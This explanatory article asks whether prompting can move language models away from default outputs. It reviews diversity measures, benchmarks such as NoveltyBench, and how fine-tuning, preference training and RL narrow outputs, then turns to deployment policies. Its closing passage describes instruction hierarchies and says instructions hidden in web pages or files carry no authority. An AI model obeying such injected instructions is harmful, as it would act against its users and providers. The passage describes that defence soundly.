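# Can a prompt architecture push a language model beyond the outputs its training and deployment favour?

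## What would count as pushing a model beyond its distribution?

A large language model is a program that continues text one token at a time. A token is a short piece of text, often a whole word and sometimes part of one. At each step the model computes a probability for every token in a fixed vocabulary. After "The capital of France is", nearly all the probability goes to "Paris" and the rest is spread over every other token. A separate program, the sampler, draws one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The reply ends when the sampler draws a special end marker.

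The probability of a whole reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling More, Getting Less*, write it as

$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{d} p(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x)$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y$ a reply of $d$ tokens, and $y_{<t}$ the tokens drawn before step $t$. Suppose a user wants a name for a horse, and the model gives "Silver" a probability of 0.5 as the first token and then "Mist" 0.4 as the second. "Silver Mist" has a probability of 0.2, before counting the end marker. The output distribution is the full set of such probabilities, one for every possible reply to $x$. Rios-Sialer (2026), in *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs*, pictures it as a tree, with a branch for each possible next token and a leaf for each finished reply. The helpful assistant that people meet in a chat window occupies certain paths through the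 tree. Refusals, other characters and gibberish sit on other branches of the same tree.

Developers shape these probabilities in two stages. They first train a base model only to predict text from a very large collection of documents. Post-training then turns it into an assistant, using demonstrations of good replies, comparisons between replies, and rewards. The assistant's defaults are the outputs it produces most often when the prompt asks for nothing unusual. A default may differ from what a person would guess. For example, Banayeeanzade and colleagues observed that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 repeatedly answers "Valparaíso, Chile" when asked for a random city anywhere in the world.

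A deployment policy is the set of rules and settings that a provider applies when the trained model runs. It may include a system prompt (instructions placed before the user's own), a ranking of whose instructions take priority, a filter on replies, or fixed sampling settings. A default can therefore come from the product as much as from the model. The user controls the prompt, or a prompt architecture, which is a planned arrangement of instructions, roles, examples and successive model calls. The term "prompt architecture" has no settled technical meaning and covers everything from one added sentence to a program that feeds the output of one call into the next.

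### Why "outside the distribution" is ambiguous

A prompt cannot literally push a model beyond its distribution, because the sampler draws every token from a distribution the model has just computed. The prompt changes the condition $x$ but not the weights, the billions of numbers fixed in training. For example, the same weights produce different distributions for "Name a tree" and "Name a tree few people have heard of", and a reply that is rare under one may be typical under the other.

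Zero probability does not supply a boundary either. The last step of the model's computation turns a raw score $z_i$ for each token into a probability:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

A language model's softmax uses exponentials, which are always positive, so every token has some probability after any text, and so does almost every string. The exceptions come from rounding and from samplers that cut off unlikely tokens.

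A reply can have a very low probability without being unusual. A story of 200 tokens, each with a probability of one half when drawn, has a total probability of about $6 \times 10^{-61}$, yet it may be the most clichéd story the model produces. Rarity therefore has to be a property of kinds of reply, and much of the difficulty in measuring it arises because somebody has to decide which replies are of the same kind.

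People who talk about pushing a model beyond its distribution usually mean one of four things:

1. Departure from the default: the output differs from the reply to a plain prompt. Someone asks for a condiment, rules out ketchup and gets mustard.
2. Rare but valid: the output is a good answer that a plain prompt seldom produces. Someone asks for a vegetable and gets a potato. An output of this kind is an outlier.
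3. Out of reach: no prompt can draw the output or behaviour from these weights. Someone asks for a friend's unlisted phone number, which was never in the training data.
4. New to the training data: the content appears nowhere in what the model learned from. Someone asks for a bedtime story and gets a plot that no book or web page in the training collection contains.

The condiment and vegetable examples come from *The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026), which gave 105 models 96 prompts such as "Name a tree. Reply with one word only." up to eight times each. Oak made up 95% of the tree answers. Among condiments other than ketchup, mustard made up 91%, so a user who rules out the default is likely to get the next most common answer. Carrot made up 92% of the vegetable answers, while potato came up 4 times in 828, so potato is an outlier for these models even though it is the more frequent word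 in ordinary English.

A test that fixes the default beforehand shows most clearly how far outputs can depart from it. *AlienBench* (Oppenlaender and Silvennoinen, 2026) uses a task from psychology in which people invent a creature from another planet. Three language models then judged each description on ten features, including symmetry, locomotion and reproduction. A feature earns a point only if it differs in kind from the usual one on Earth. For locomotion, a creature that rolls earns the point, but one with six legs doesn't because it still walks.

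When asked simply to imagine an alien creature, Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 4.26 points out of ten and GPT-6 Astra averaged 3.07. When asked for a creature as different as possible from anything on Earth, they averaged 9.82 and 9.61. One clause in a prompt can evidently move a current model a long way from its default. But a model that described the same crystalline hive mind thirty times would also score close to ten, so the score can't be used to tell whether a model is producing a wide range of rare creatures or has settled into a second default.

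The phone number example needs a qualification. A user can make a model print almost any string by pasting it into the prompt and asking for a copy, so calling an output out of reach is meaningful only under some restriction, such as a limit on the prompt's length. Researchers call the outputs that some prompt of a given length can produce the reachable set. Behaviours raise a harder problem. A user can easily get any number from 1 to 20 by asking for it, but copying can't make the model act as a fair twenty-sided die, because fairness is a property of the whole distribution and requires each number to come up in about one call out of twenty over thousands of separate calls.

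People often mistake rare outputs for impossible ones, because neither is likely to appear in a small sample. A kind of answer with a probability of one in a thousand has a 95% chance of never appearing in 50 draws. *Language Models are Lazy Poets* (2026) addresses this with a much larger sample, about 1.1 million poems from 16 open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download). The poems are often repetitive for common forms and topics, but novel ones appear even without any manipulation of the prompt or the model to encourage them. For especially unusual prompts, the variety approaches that of human poets. The paper calls this pattern laziness. Novel poems have a low probability under common prompts, and a different prompt might raise it.

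Whether a distribution has a long tail matters here as much as how concentrated it is. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) asked 15 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each. Of the 750 replies, 80.5% compared time to a river. The rest formed a long tail of other comparisons, including a pickpocket, a glacier and a calligrapher. The researchers argue that prompting could work with alternatives that already appear under the plain prompt, but that if there were no tail, the model itself would have to be changed.

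Their own data weaken the point somewhat. Much of the tail comes from five models that answered with a list of several metaphors, and 26 of the 37 comparisons never occur in a reply that commits to one. They did not test the models separately, so we don't know whether each model has its own tail.

Newness relative to the training data is the hardest of the four to establish. A rolling alien may come from a science-fiction novel in the training data, and Oppenlaender and Silvennoinen accept that they cannot use their score to distinguish a remembered creature from an invented one. Checking this requires the training data, which most leading developers do not publish, and a way to search it for ideas as well as phrases. *LLM generation novelty through the lens of semantic similarity* (2025) attempts this for two families of small open models, with human-written text as a baseline. Every model's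 novelty score differed between text written with a context to continue and text written without one, so a score from one kind of prompt does not apply to another.

### Measuring a departure

The oldest measures of variety count words. The usual one, described in *The Vendi Score* (Friedman and Dieng, 2022), divides the number of different n-grams (runs of $n$ consecutive words) in a set of texts by the total number of n-grams. This can give a high score to texts that differ only in wording. For example, "The old man walked home" and "An elderly gentleman strolled back to his house" say much the same thing, but they get the highest possible score when single words are counted, because none of their thirteen words repeats.

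Post-training can make a model's stories far more varied in vocabulary but more alike in content. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) generated sixteen replies to each of a set of story prompts, with the base version of an open model called Olmo 3 and with a version post-trained to reason before it answers. From the base to the post-trained model, a word-level measure of diversity rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while a measure of distance in meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. A prompt that asks for fresh language can also make replies look more varied than their ideas are, because wording is much easier to change than ideas.

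Measures of meaning usually use sentence embeddings. A separate model converts each text into a list of several hundred numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The cosine similarity of two lists is 1 when they point in the same direction and near 0 when they are unrelated. The distance is 1 minus the similarity, and averaging it over all pairs of replies gives a score for the set.

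It is hard to know what similarity score counts as high. Jiang and colleagues argued in 2025 that models form an "Artificial Hivemind", partly because so many replies to the same prompt had a similarity above 0.8. They compared these with replies to unrelated prompts, which typically score about 0.11. Schaeffer and colleagues used a stricter comparison, replies to the same prompt that express different ideas, and found that between 20% and 32% of those pairs also scored above 0.8. The embedding reflects the topic, format and house style that two answers to one question share, as well as their ideas. The original same-prompt pairs passed 0.8 two to three times as often as the pairs with different ideas, so some convergence remains, but a high similarity does not prove that two ideas are the same.

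A measure can also make a model's content look more unusual than it is. In a pilot for the census, Parikh found that an embedding measure ranked Baidu's Ernie 4.5 as the clearest outlier in content, but its distance from other models came from verbosity and formatting. When limited to one-word answers, Ernie fell in the more conformist half of the models, and every answer it gave was also given by another model.

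A plain average of distances has a further defect, which the Vendi score corrects. Friedman and Dieng took the idea from ecology, where researchers express the diversity of a habitat as an effective number of species. For $n$ replies, the score starts from a table $K$ of similarities between every pair, with 1 on the diagonal. Dividing $K$ by $n$ gives a matrix whose eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ are never negative and add up to 1, so they behave like the shares of separate groups. The score is the exponential of their entropy, a standard measure of how evenly shares are spread:

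$$VS = \exp\Big(-\sum_i \lambda_i \log \lambda_i\Big)$$

It runs from 1, when all the replies are identical, to $n$, when none resembles any other. *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* (2026), a taxonomy of diversity measures, groups it with others that express diversity as an effective number of distinct items.

Suppose a model gives ten answers to "Name a tree", five of them "oak" and five "willow". If identical answers have similarity 1 and different ones 0, the table has two five-by-five blocks of ones and zeros elsewhere. After division by ten, each block contributes one eigenvalue of $5/10 = 0.5$, and the other eight are zero. The entropy is $\log 2$, so the score is exactly 2, which matches the two equally common answers. With nine oaks and one willow, the nonzero eigenvalues are 0.9 and 0.1, and the score drops to about 1.38 because the single willow adds little.

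With four equal groups the score would be 4, and with eight it would be 8. The average distance between answers would rise more slowly, from 0.5 for two groups to 0.75 for four and 0.875 for eight.

Any fault in the similarity measure carries over to the score. Suppose an embedding gives "oak" and "willow" a similarity of 0.8, as it might for two different answers to one prompt. The five-and-five case then has eigenvalues of 0.9 and 0.1 and scores 1.38, the same as nine oaks and one willow when the similarity between them is zero. The score also doesn't show how common each answer is. An effective number close to 2 can mean two equally common answers, or one dominant answer and several rare ones, and the prospects for prompting differ between these cases. A test of whether a prompt has reached outliers should therefore examine the list of answers as well as the score.

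### Why nonsense must not count

A string of random characters is rarer than any poem and about as far from the default as text can get, so a measure that rewarded distance alone would rank it highest. Banayeeanzade and colleagues therefore measure validity and diversity separately. If $V$ is the set of valid replies to a prompt, validity is the total probability that falls on $V$. Diversity is the effective number of valid replies, calculated from the valid part of the distribution alone and divided by the size of $V$.

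A model asked to roll a twenty-sided die might return 13, 14, 15 or 17, each equally often, in 95 of every 100 calls and a joke in the other five. Its validity is 0.95 and its diversity is $4/20$, or 0.2. More jokes would lower the validity without changing the diversity.

The precaution matters because improbable continuations include both valid and invalid ones. Sampling less probable continuations brings in more of both, a trade-off that a later section discusses. In the census, Microsoft's small Phi-4 differs most from the other models in its answers, 32% of which no other model gave. Parikh checked 22 of these unique answers by hand. Fifteen were good examples of their category, such as "pectolite", and most of the rest did not fit the category, such as "barometer" for a kind of weather.

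Errors also make base models look more diverse than they are. On MBPP, a set of programming problems, Karouzos and colleagues attribute only 38% of the loss of diversity after post-training to narrowing among correct programs. On IFEval, which tests whether replies follow instructions about format, the figure is 83%.

Rios-Sialer objects that a yes-or-no test of validity is itself prescriptive, and that useful variation can be counted as error when the people who set the test have not said which differences matter to them. The objection is somewhat persuasive for fiction, where a reply that breaks the expected form may be the valuable one, but much less so for trees.

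### NoveltyBench

*NoveltyBench*, the benchmark that researchers cite most directly for this problem, combines both requirements. Zhang, Diddee and colleagues (2025) assembled 1,100 prompts that a group of people would answer in many different ways. They wrote 100 themselves, covering random choices, factual questions with many right answers, creative writing and matters of opinion, and took the other 1,000 from real conversations with ChatGPT. Each model answers every prompt ten times in separate conversations, at a temperature of 1, which leaves the model's probabilities unaltered.

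The researchers count two answers as the same if a user who has seen one would not benefit from seeing the other. For example, two stories with the same plot but different character names count as one answer. The researchers labelled 1,000 pairs of answers and trained a classifier on them to apply this rule. The main text reports that the classifier agreed with people on 79% of another 100 pairs, but an appendix gives 71%, so small gaps between models are weak evidence of a real difference.

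The distinct score is the number of different answers among the ten. The utility score also accounts for quality, which a separate model rates from 1 to 10, and gives no credit for repeats. It assumes a 0.8 probability that the user will ask for another answer each time, so later answers count for less. A model that gives the same flawless answer ten times scores about 2.2 out of 10.

| Model | Distinct answers in ten | Utility (out of 10) |
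|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.76 | 2.36 |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 2.25 | 2.64 |
| GPT-4o | 2.88 | 3.27 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.20 | 3.39 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 5.66 | 4.63 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 6.74 | 2.81 |

The strongest proprietary models of the time gave fewer than three different answers in ten. The smallest model in the test, Llama 3.2 1B, gave the most different answers but had a lower utility than GPT-4o because so many of them were poor. When asked to name a dappled-grey filly, GPT-4o offered Silver Mist (three times, in three spellings), Luna Cascade and Luna Mist. Eight of the researchers answered the same question with Jumpy, Maximus, Oolong, Winter, Teazle, Tony, Monte and Greg.

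These scores come from repeated calls with a plain prompt, so they are evidence about defaults and rare valid answers, not about the limits of what a prompt can reach. When Zhang and colleagues kept the earlier answers in the conversation and asked for a different one each time, three leading models roughly matched the variety of the human group.

All of these models are now old, and few results have been published for newer ones. The latest entries on NoveltyBench's official leaderboard date from March 2025. The leaderboard's distinct scores are also exactly one higher than the paper's for every model, so the two sets of scores are not directly comparable. *Do Semantic Distance Tests Actually Predict Creativity in LLMs?* (2026) compares creativity tests but gives no NoveltyBench score for Claude Opus 4.6 or Gemini 2.5 Pro. *Shared Nature, Unique Nurture* (2026) uses NoveltyBench to test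 a system built around existing models, and reports a 28% rise in the distinct score of GPT-4o mini, a model from 2024.

For current models, the census is the closest substitute. Parikh scores each model in bits, by how improbable its answers are given the other models' answers. An answer that makes up half of the other models' replies scores 1 bit, and one that makes up an eighth scores 3. GPT-6.1 Sol averages 1.24 bits and Claude Sonnet 5.5 averages 1.98, compared with 2.06 for the much older GPT-3.5. In 18 of the 20 categories with comparable human data, the models as a group concentrate on fewer answers than people do. One-word replies cannot show how much a model varies a plot or an argument, but they show that the newest models still have defaults.

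## How does training pull outputs toward a default?

Some narrowing seems to occur before post-training begins. In *Do Large Language Models Capture the Diversity in their Training Data?*, Wu and Farnia (2026) studied three families of open models (OLMo, Pythia and GPT-Neo) whose training text is public. They gave a model the first three to five tokens of passages from that text and had it generate the next two to four. Using a measure related to the Vendi score, they calculated how much the continuations varied beyond what the different openings would explain.

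For OLMo, the effective number of distinct continuations was 339 in the training text and 297 in the model's output, about 12% lower. The shortfall was about 8% for Pythia and GPT-Neo. The sampler can't have caused these shortfalls, because in these runs it drew from the model's unaltered probabilities. When it always took the most probable token, the shortfall grew to 31–35%. But the continuations are only a few tokens long, too short to contain a plot or an argument, so these figures don't measure how many ideas the models have lost.

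Training a model to predict text does not reward a narrow range of outputs. Developers adjust the weights to lower the cross-entropy, the average of $-\log q$, where $q$ is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. If "oak" comes next in half of all cases and "elm" in a tenth, the loss is lowest when the model gives them probabilities of 0.5 and 0.1.

Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, turn this into a bound. They measure narrowness by the collision probability $C$, the chance that two independent replies to the same prompt are identical. For data with distribution $p$ and a model with distribution $q$,

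$$|C(p) - C(q)| \le \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q)}$$

The term on the right is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which here equals the amount by which the model's loss exceeds the lowest possible loss. A model that fits its data almost perfectly must therefore be almost exactly as varied as the data. The gap Wu and Farnia found presumably reflects imperfect fit.

### Demonstrations

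Post-training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which developers train the base model on prompts paired with good replies. The loss is the same as in pretraining, but the data are much narrower than the public internet. If nearly every demonstration bedtime story features a brave little fox, a model that fits them well will write about brave little foxes.

Several studies have found that post-training makes a model's outputs less varied. In *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026), the models that fitted their post-training data most closely gave the least varied outputs, and variety fell as the number of examples grew. Larger models' outputs also varied less in meaning than smaller models' outputs, but only after post-training. *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports a consistent loss of variety across model families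 and datasets. It suggests that this happens because the model loses information from its earlier training and neglects patterns that are rare in the demonstrations. This neglect could narrow a model's outputs even when its demonstrations are fairly varied.

But demonstrations can also make a model more varied. Skobelev and colleagues fine-tuned four small models on people's answers to three large social surveys. Before fine-tuning, three of the four repeated answers 1.6 to 2.9 times as often as the human respondents did. With enough survey data, all four came close to the human level. On a set of programming problems, some models initially wrote more varied programs than people do, and fine-tuning moved those models toward the human level too.

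The difference probably arises because a survey contains thousands of people's answers to one question, while demonstrations typically contain one reply to each prompt. *When Reasoning Narrows the Move* (2026) examines this with board games, where several moves may be equally good. Models trained in the standard way became more accurate but lost more variety than the gain in accuracy required. Showing models several optimal moves for each position preserved some of the variety at similar performance. The study covers only small games without chance and mainly one family of models.

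### The taste for typical text

After the demonstrations, developers usually ask people to compare two replies to a prompt and choose the better one. They train a separate reward model to give higher scores to the kind of reply people choose, then train the language model to produce replies that score highly.

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, a different group from the one behind NoveltyBench, argue that the choices carry a bias toward familiar text. They draw on psychology, where people tend to like what they have met before and to trust text that is easy to read. They call the tendency typicality bias. For a given prompt, their reward for a reply $y$ amounts to

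$$r(y) = u(y) + \alpha \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y) + \epsilon$$

Here $u(y)$ is the real quality of the reply $y$, $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$ is the probability that the base model produces it, and $\epsilon$ is noise that depends only on the prompt. If $\alpha$ is positive, the more probable of two equally good replies gets a higher reward.

Reward alone would let the model drift into strange text that happens to score well, so the usual objective includes a penalty for moving away from the reference model:

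$$\max_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(y)\big] - \beta \, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

The KL term is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over the new model's replies, and $\beta$ sets how much a departure costs. The whole objective is therefore a sum over replies:

$$\sum_y \pi(y)\left[r(y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right]$$

The probabilities must add up to 1. At the maximum, moving a little probability from one reply to another can't raise the total, so the derivative with respect to $\pi(y)$ must be the same constant for every reply:

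$$r(y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} - \beta = \lambda$$

Solving for $\pi(y)$ gives the best possible model under this objective:

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

Now put the biased reward into the exponent. The bonus $\alpha \log \pi_{\text{ref}}$, divided by $\beta$ and exponentiated, becomes $\pi_{\text{ref}}^{\alpha/\beta}$. The noise is the same for every reply to a prompt, so it disappears when the probabilities are rescaled to add up to 1. What remains is

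$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\gamma}\, e^{u(y)/\beta}$$

where $\gamma = 1 + \alpha/\beta$.

Any positive $\alpha$ makes $\gamma$ greater than 1. Raising probabilities to a power above 1 and rescaling them is called sharpening, because it makes likely replies more likely and rare ones rarer. The quality term can still make a clearly better reply the most likely one. Among equally good replies, that term is constant, so their relative probabilities depend only on how typical they are.

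Suppose a base model has four equally good names for a boat, with probabilities of 50%, 30%, 15% and 5%, and that $\alpha$ is twice $\beta$, so $\gamma = 3$. Cubing each probability and dividing by the sum of the cubes, 0.1555, gives the new probabilities.

| Name | Base probability | Cubed | After rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kittiwake | 50% | 0.125 | 80% |
| Second Wind | 30% | 0.027 | 17% |
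| Marmalade | 15% | 0.003375 | 2% |
| Tuesday | 5% | 0.000125 | 0.08% |

If the names are treated as completely dissimilar, sharpening lowers the Vendi score from 3.13 to 1.77. A user who asked the base model thirty times would have a 79% chance of seeing Tuesday at least once, compared with about 2% after sharpening. Tuesday is still a possible output, though, and the names keep the same order of probability. If a different prompt made Tuesday the base model's most probable name, sharpening would raise its probability. Zhang and colleagues base their remedy, verbalized sampling, on the idea that different prompts have different most probable outputs.

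To test for the bias, they used HelpSteer, a collection of replies that people rated for correctness and overall helpfulness. They formed 6,874 pairs of replies to the same prompt with the same correctness rating, and checked whether people rated the more probable reply as more helpful. On average, people did favour the more typical reply, with $\alpha$ estimated at 0.57 ± 0.07 using probabilities from the base version of Llama 3.1 405B and 0.65 ± 0.07 using those from the base version of GLM 4.5.

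Two equally correct replies can still differ in quality, though. A clearly organised reply may be both more probable and more helpful, in which case part of $\alpha$ reflects merit rather than bias.

The size of the effect is also much less certain than its direction. The formula for $\gamma$ uses the log-probability of a whole reply, but Zhang and colleagues fitted $\alpha$ to the average log-probability per token. For a 200-token reply, a weight of 0.57 on the average equals a weight of 0.00285 on the total. With $\beta = 0.1$, putting 0.57 straight into the formula gives $\gamma = 6.7$, while the converted weight gives 1.03, which is hardly any sharpening. With $\beta = 0.001$, the converted weight gives 3.85. These figures also assume that a reward model uses the same scale as the human ratings, so the HelpSteer result alone can't establish the value of $\gamma$.

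### Collapse without biased annotators

The same objective can narrow a model even if the annotators have no taste for typical text. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, compare two replies under the optimal solution:

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi^*(y_2)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2)} \exp\left(\frac{r(y_1) - r(y_2)}{\beta}\right)$$

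If the rewards are equal, the exponential is 1 and the ratio stays the same as in the base model. The four boat names would keep their probabilities of 50%, 30%, 15% and 5%, however weak the penalty, so training would neither sharpen the distribution nor make rare answers more likely. A base model that strongly favours one good answer will still favour it after training, which GX-Chen and colleagues also count as a form of collapse.

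Small differences in reward have enormous effects when $\beta$ is low. With $\beta = 0.001$, which they describe as a common setting, a reward advantage of 0.1 multiplies a reply's relative probability by $e^{100}$, or more than $10^{43}$. Suppose the reward model scores Tuesday 0.1 above Kittiwake and the other two names. Tuesday and Kittiwake would be equally likely at a $\beta$ of about 0.043, and at 0.001 the model would name almost every boat Tuesday. The default can therefore be an answer that was rare in the base model.

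Papers differ on whether the penalty prevents this. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that, under a KL penalty, every answer the base model could give keeps a probability above zero, and concludes that the model can't collapse. The proof is correct, but an answer with a probability of $10^{-43}$ will never appear in practice. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the collapse to the reward term, which the penalty opposes but doesn't remove. When training maximises average reward, alternating between two answers gains nothing if they are equally good, and lowers the average if one is slightly worse.

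The pull toward a default then depends on whether reward models give equal scores to equally good answers. For *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 25 human ratings for each of several hundred replies to open-ended prompts. The scores of six leading reward models correlated less strongly with the average human rating among replies of similar quality. Some of that drop is statistical, since correlations tend to fall when the range of quality is narrower. Still, a reward model seems unlikely to give two different poems exactly the same score, and a small arbitrary difference is enough for training to favour one of them.

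Reinforcement learning on mathematics and code is a partial exception. A program can check each answer and award 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, so all right answers get the same reward. The formula predicts that wrong answers will nearly vanish while the right ones keep their relative frequencies.

### Where the variety disappears

The rival explanations make different predictions about where variety should be lost and which answers should survive.

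| Explanation | Where variety should fall | Which answers should survive |
|---|---|---|
| Annotators prefer typical text | Training on human preferences | Those the base model already favoured |
| The objective magnifies differences in reward | Any training that maximises reward, especially with a weak penalty | Those with the highest reward, common or rare |
| The training data are narrow | Whichever stage has the least varied data | Those common in the data |

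The most detailed evidence comes from Olmo 3, whose developers published its intermediate versions, or checkpoints. Karouzos and colleagues compared 13 of them on 15 tasks, generating 16 replies to each prompt with the same sampling settings. The checkpoints covered three training routes from one base model. The Think route produces a model that reasons before answering, and the Instruct route produces one that answers directly. Both routes train the model on demonstrations, then with direct preference optimisation (DPO), then with reinforcement learning. DPO uses pairs of better and worse replies without a separate reward model, but its ideal solution has the same form as the one derived above. The RL-Zero route applies reinforcement learning directly to the base model.

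The table gives the change at each stage in the average distance in meaning between replies, as a percentage of the base model's.

| Route | Demonstrations | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

The demonstrations account for most of the loss of variety in Think and more than half of it in Instruct. Think learned from about 2.3 million reasoning examples written by only two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. After Think's first training stage, the developers trained it on the Instruct demonstrations, which came from a wider range of sources. This restored some of the variety that the Think demonstrations had removed, which fits well with the explanation that narrow data caused the loss. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the data, because retraining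 a model whose outputs have already narrowed may also have some effect.

Across the tasks, the effective number of replies that differed in meaning fell from about 3.4 out of 16 to 1.8, while a measure of variety in wording stayed level or rose. The stories described in the previous section are an extreme case of this pattern.

The reinforcement learning results count against a simple version of the objective explanation. These runs had no KL penalty, yet Think regained a little variety and the RL-Zero models kept nearly all of theirs. Part of the reason may be that all correct answers earn the same reward. Another reason is that RL-Zero changed the model much less. Its versions solved between 50% and 61% of the problems in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions, compared with 93% for Think, and a judge model rated their stories above the base model's only half the time. Reinforcement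 learning did narrow Instruct's answers on GSM8K, removing variety equal to 37% of the base model's.

Zhang and colleagues' own data cast doubt on typicality bias as the main cause. They measured the variety of poems from Tulu 3, another open model family, after each stage of training. The score was 45.4% for the base model, 20.8% after training on demonstrations and 10.8% after preference training with DPO. About 70% of the total loss therefore came before preference training. Preference training then roughly halved the remaining variety, so the bias may still matter a good deal. People who write or select demonstrations could also prefer typical text, but the HelpSteer test does not measure that.

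Preference training can also cause failures that a bias toward typical text wouldn't explain. *ECHO* (2026) trained Llama-2-7B to rank lists of options for a driving agent. On 600 new lists, the model put the right option first 99.5% of the time. But when it had to write, almost every sample repeated the meaningless token "textt", to which the base model had assigned a very low probability. Fourteen of 17 base models collapsed under the same kind of training, most of them onto a single token. Commercial assistants don't behave like this, so the result shows a risk of ranking objectives but doesn't explain those assistants' defaults.

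For these open models, narrow demonstrations best explain the largest losses of variety, with preference training adding to them. But Think and Instruct ended with almost the same variety despite their different data. Karouzos and colleagues infer that data determine when and how sharply a model's outputs narrow, but that raising the final level of variety may require changing the training method.

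They also tested whether Think gives similar answers because it always reasons first, by inserting an empty reasoning section so that the model answered at once. Variety of meaning did not recover, apart from small rises on stories and on instructions about format, and accuracy on GSM8K fell by 18%. They conclude that the narrowing is in the weights and that changes made while the model runs can't fix it on their own. The experiment supports the first conclusion better than the second, because it removed the reasoning without asking the model for anything unusual.

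### Fewer wrong answers or fewer right ones?

Some of the lost variety is wrong answers, and losing those doesn't hurt the user. Karouzos and colleagues measured variety again among only the correct replies, on six tasks where a program can check the answer, to separate this effect from a narrowing of right answers.

Narrowing among correct replies explains less than 10% of the lost variety on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, but between 57% and 64% on the mathematics tasks.

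The narrowing of right answers limits a common way to improve accuracy, which is to generate many answers and take the most frequent. On GSM8K, this raised the base model's accuracy by 24 points and Think's by only 0.4. Think had little room to improve, but its 16 answers were also so similar that the extra ones added almost no information. On TruthfulQA, which asks about common misconceptions, taking the most frequent answer made every model less accurate, because each model tended to repeat the misconception across its answers.

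No such check exists for stories or contested opinions. On PRISM, a collection of prompts that includes value-laden questions, Think lost 78% of the base model's variety. On stories it lost 63%, although a judge model preferred its stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time. Many of the base model's stories were probably incoherent, and losing those does no harm. But a judge that is itself a post-trained language model may also favour typical text, so its preferences don't establish that all the missing stories were bad.

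### Why different companies' models give similar answers

Training may narrow different developers' models in similar ways, which would limit the variety a user gets by asking several models. Jiang and colleagues tested this on more than 70 models and reported 25 in detail. Each model answered each of 100 open-ended prompts 50 times. Across pairs of different models, the average similarity between replies, measured with sentence embeddings, ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, made by companies in different countries, scored 0.81, and both used the phrase "Elevate your iPhone with our" in a description of phone cases. Two models gave an identical motto for a self-help page, but both were versions of Alibaba's Qwen.

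These scores overstate the convergence. In the re-examination by Schaeffer and colleagues, replies to the same prompt that expressed different ideas typically scored 0.70 to 0.72, near the lower end of the range between models. Jiang and colleagues also took the 50 most similar replies to each prompt and found that they came from about eight of the 25 models on average. That average would be 1 if the models had nothing in common and about 22 if replies showed no sign of which model wrote them.

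The most famous example has a similar problem. Jiang and colleagues reported that metaphors about time fall into two main groups, "time is a river" and "time is a weaver". When Schaeffer and colleagues labelled the replies of 43 of the original models by content, they found even more concentration, with 90.2% mentioning a river and only 3.3% anything to do with weaving. But time was among the least varied of the twelve topics they tried with newer models. People have also compared time to a river since antiquity, so the models may partly be reproducing a human habit, and neither study has matched human answers to test this.

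Oak also dominated the tree answers in Parikh's census, so the evidence for convergence doesn't depend on embeddings alone. The cause of the convergence is still unsettled. Jiang and colleagues suggest that models share data sources or train on text that other models wrote. Olmo 3 clearly did the second, since its demonstrations came from models made by OpenAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek. Typicality bias would also make models converge if their base models learn from much the same text, because sharpening would push each of them toward the same most likely outputs. Arbitrary differences in reward would be more likely to make models diverge, unless their developers' reward models made the same mistakes.

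## What do deployment policies and sampling settings change?

A prompt sent to a commercial assistant always passes through other software as well as the model. Suppose a parent types "Tell my daughter a bedtime story" into a chat app. The provider's software puts a system prompt in front of the request and wraps both in a chat template, a set of markers showing where each speaker's turn begins and ends. A classifier, usually a smaller model, may check the request for prohibited content. A filter may also check the model's story before the parent sees it.

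Any of these steps can change the output. If the system prompt asks for short replies, the parent gets a short story and may think the model usually writes briefly. Personality presets, such as a menu option for a blunter or warmer assistant, typically add instructions in the same way. A later section shows that a role assigned like this can fade over a long conversation.

### Which defaults can users change?

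OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company's models should behave, separates fixed rules from defaults that users and developers (people or companies that build products on the model) can override. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, every policy and instruction has an authority level, and when two conflict, the model should follow the one with the higher level.

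UCSF's guide *OpenAI Policies & Instructions*, which refers to the December 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, lists the levels of authority from highest to lowest as root, system, developer and user. Guidelines are defaults that rank below a user's request. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, by the blogger thezvi, describes an earlier version that placed guidelines just below the user and "untrusted text" at the bottom. Untrusted text includes web pages and files that the model reads, so an instruction hidden in a web page should have no authority of its own.

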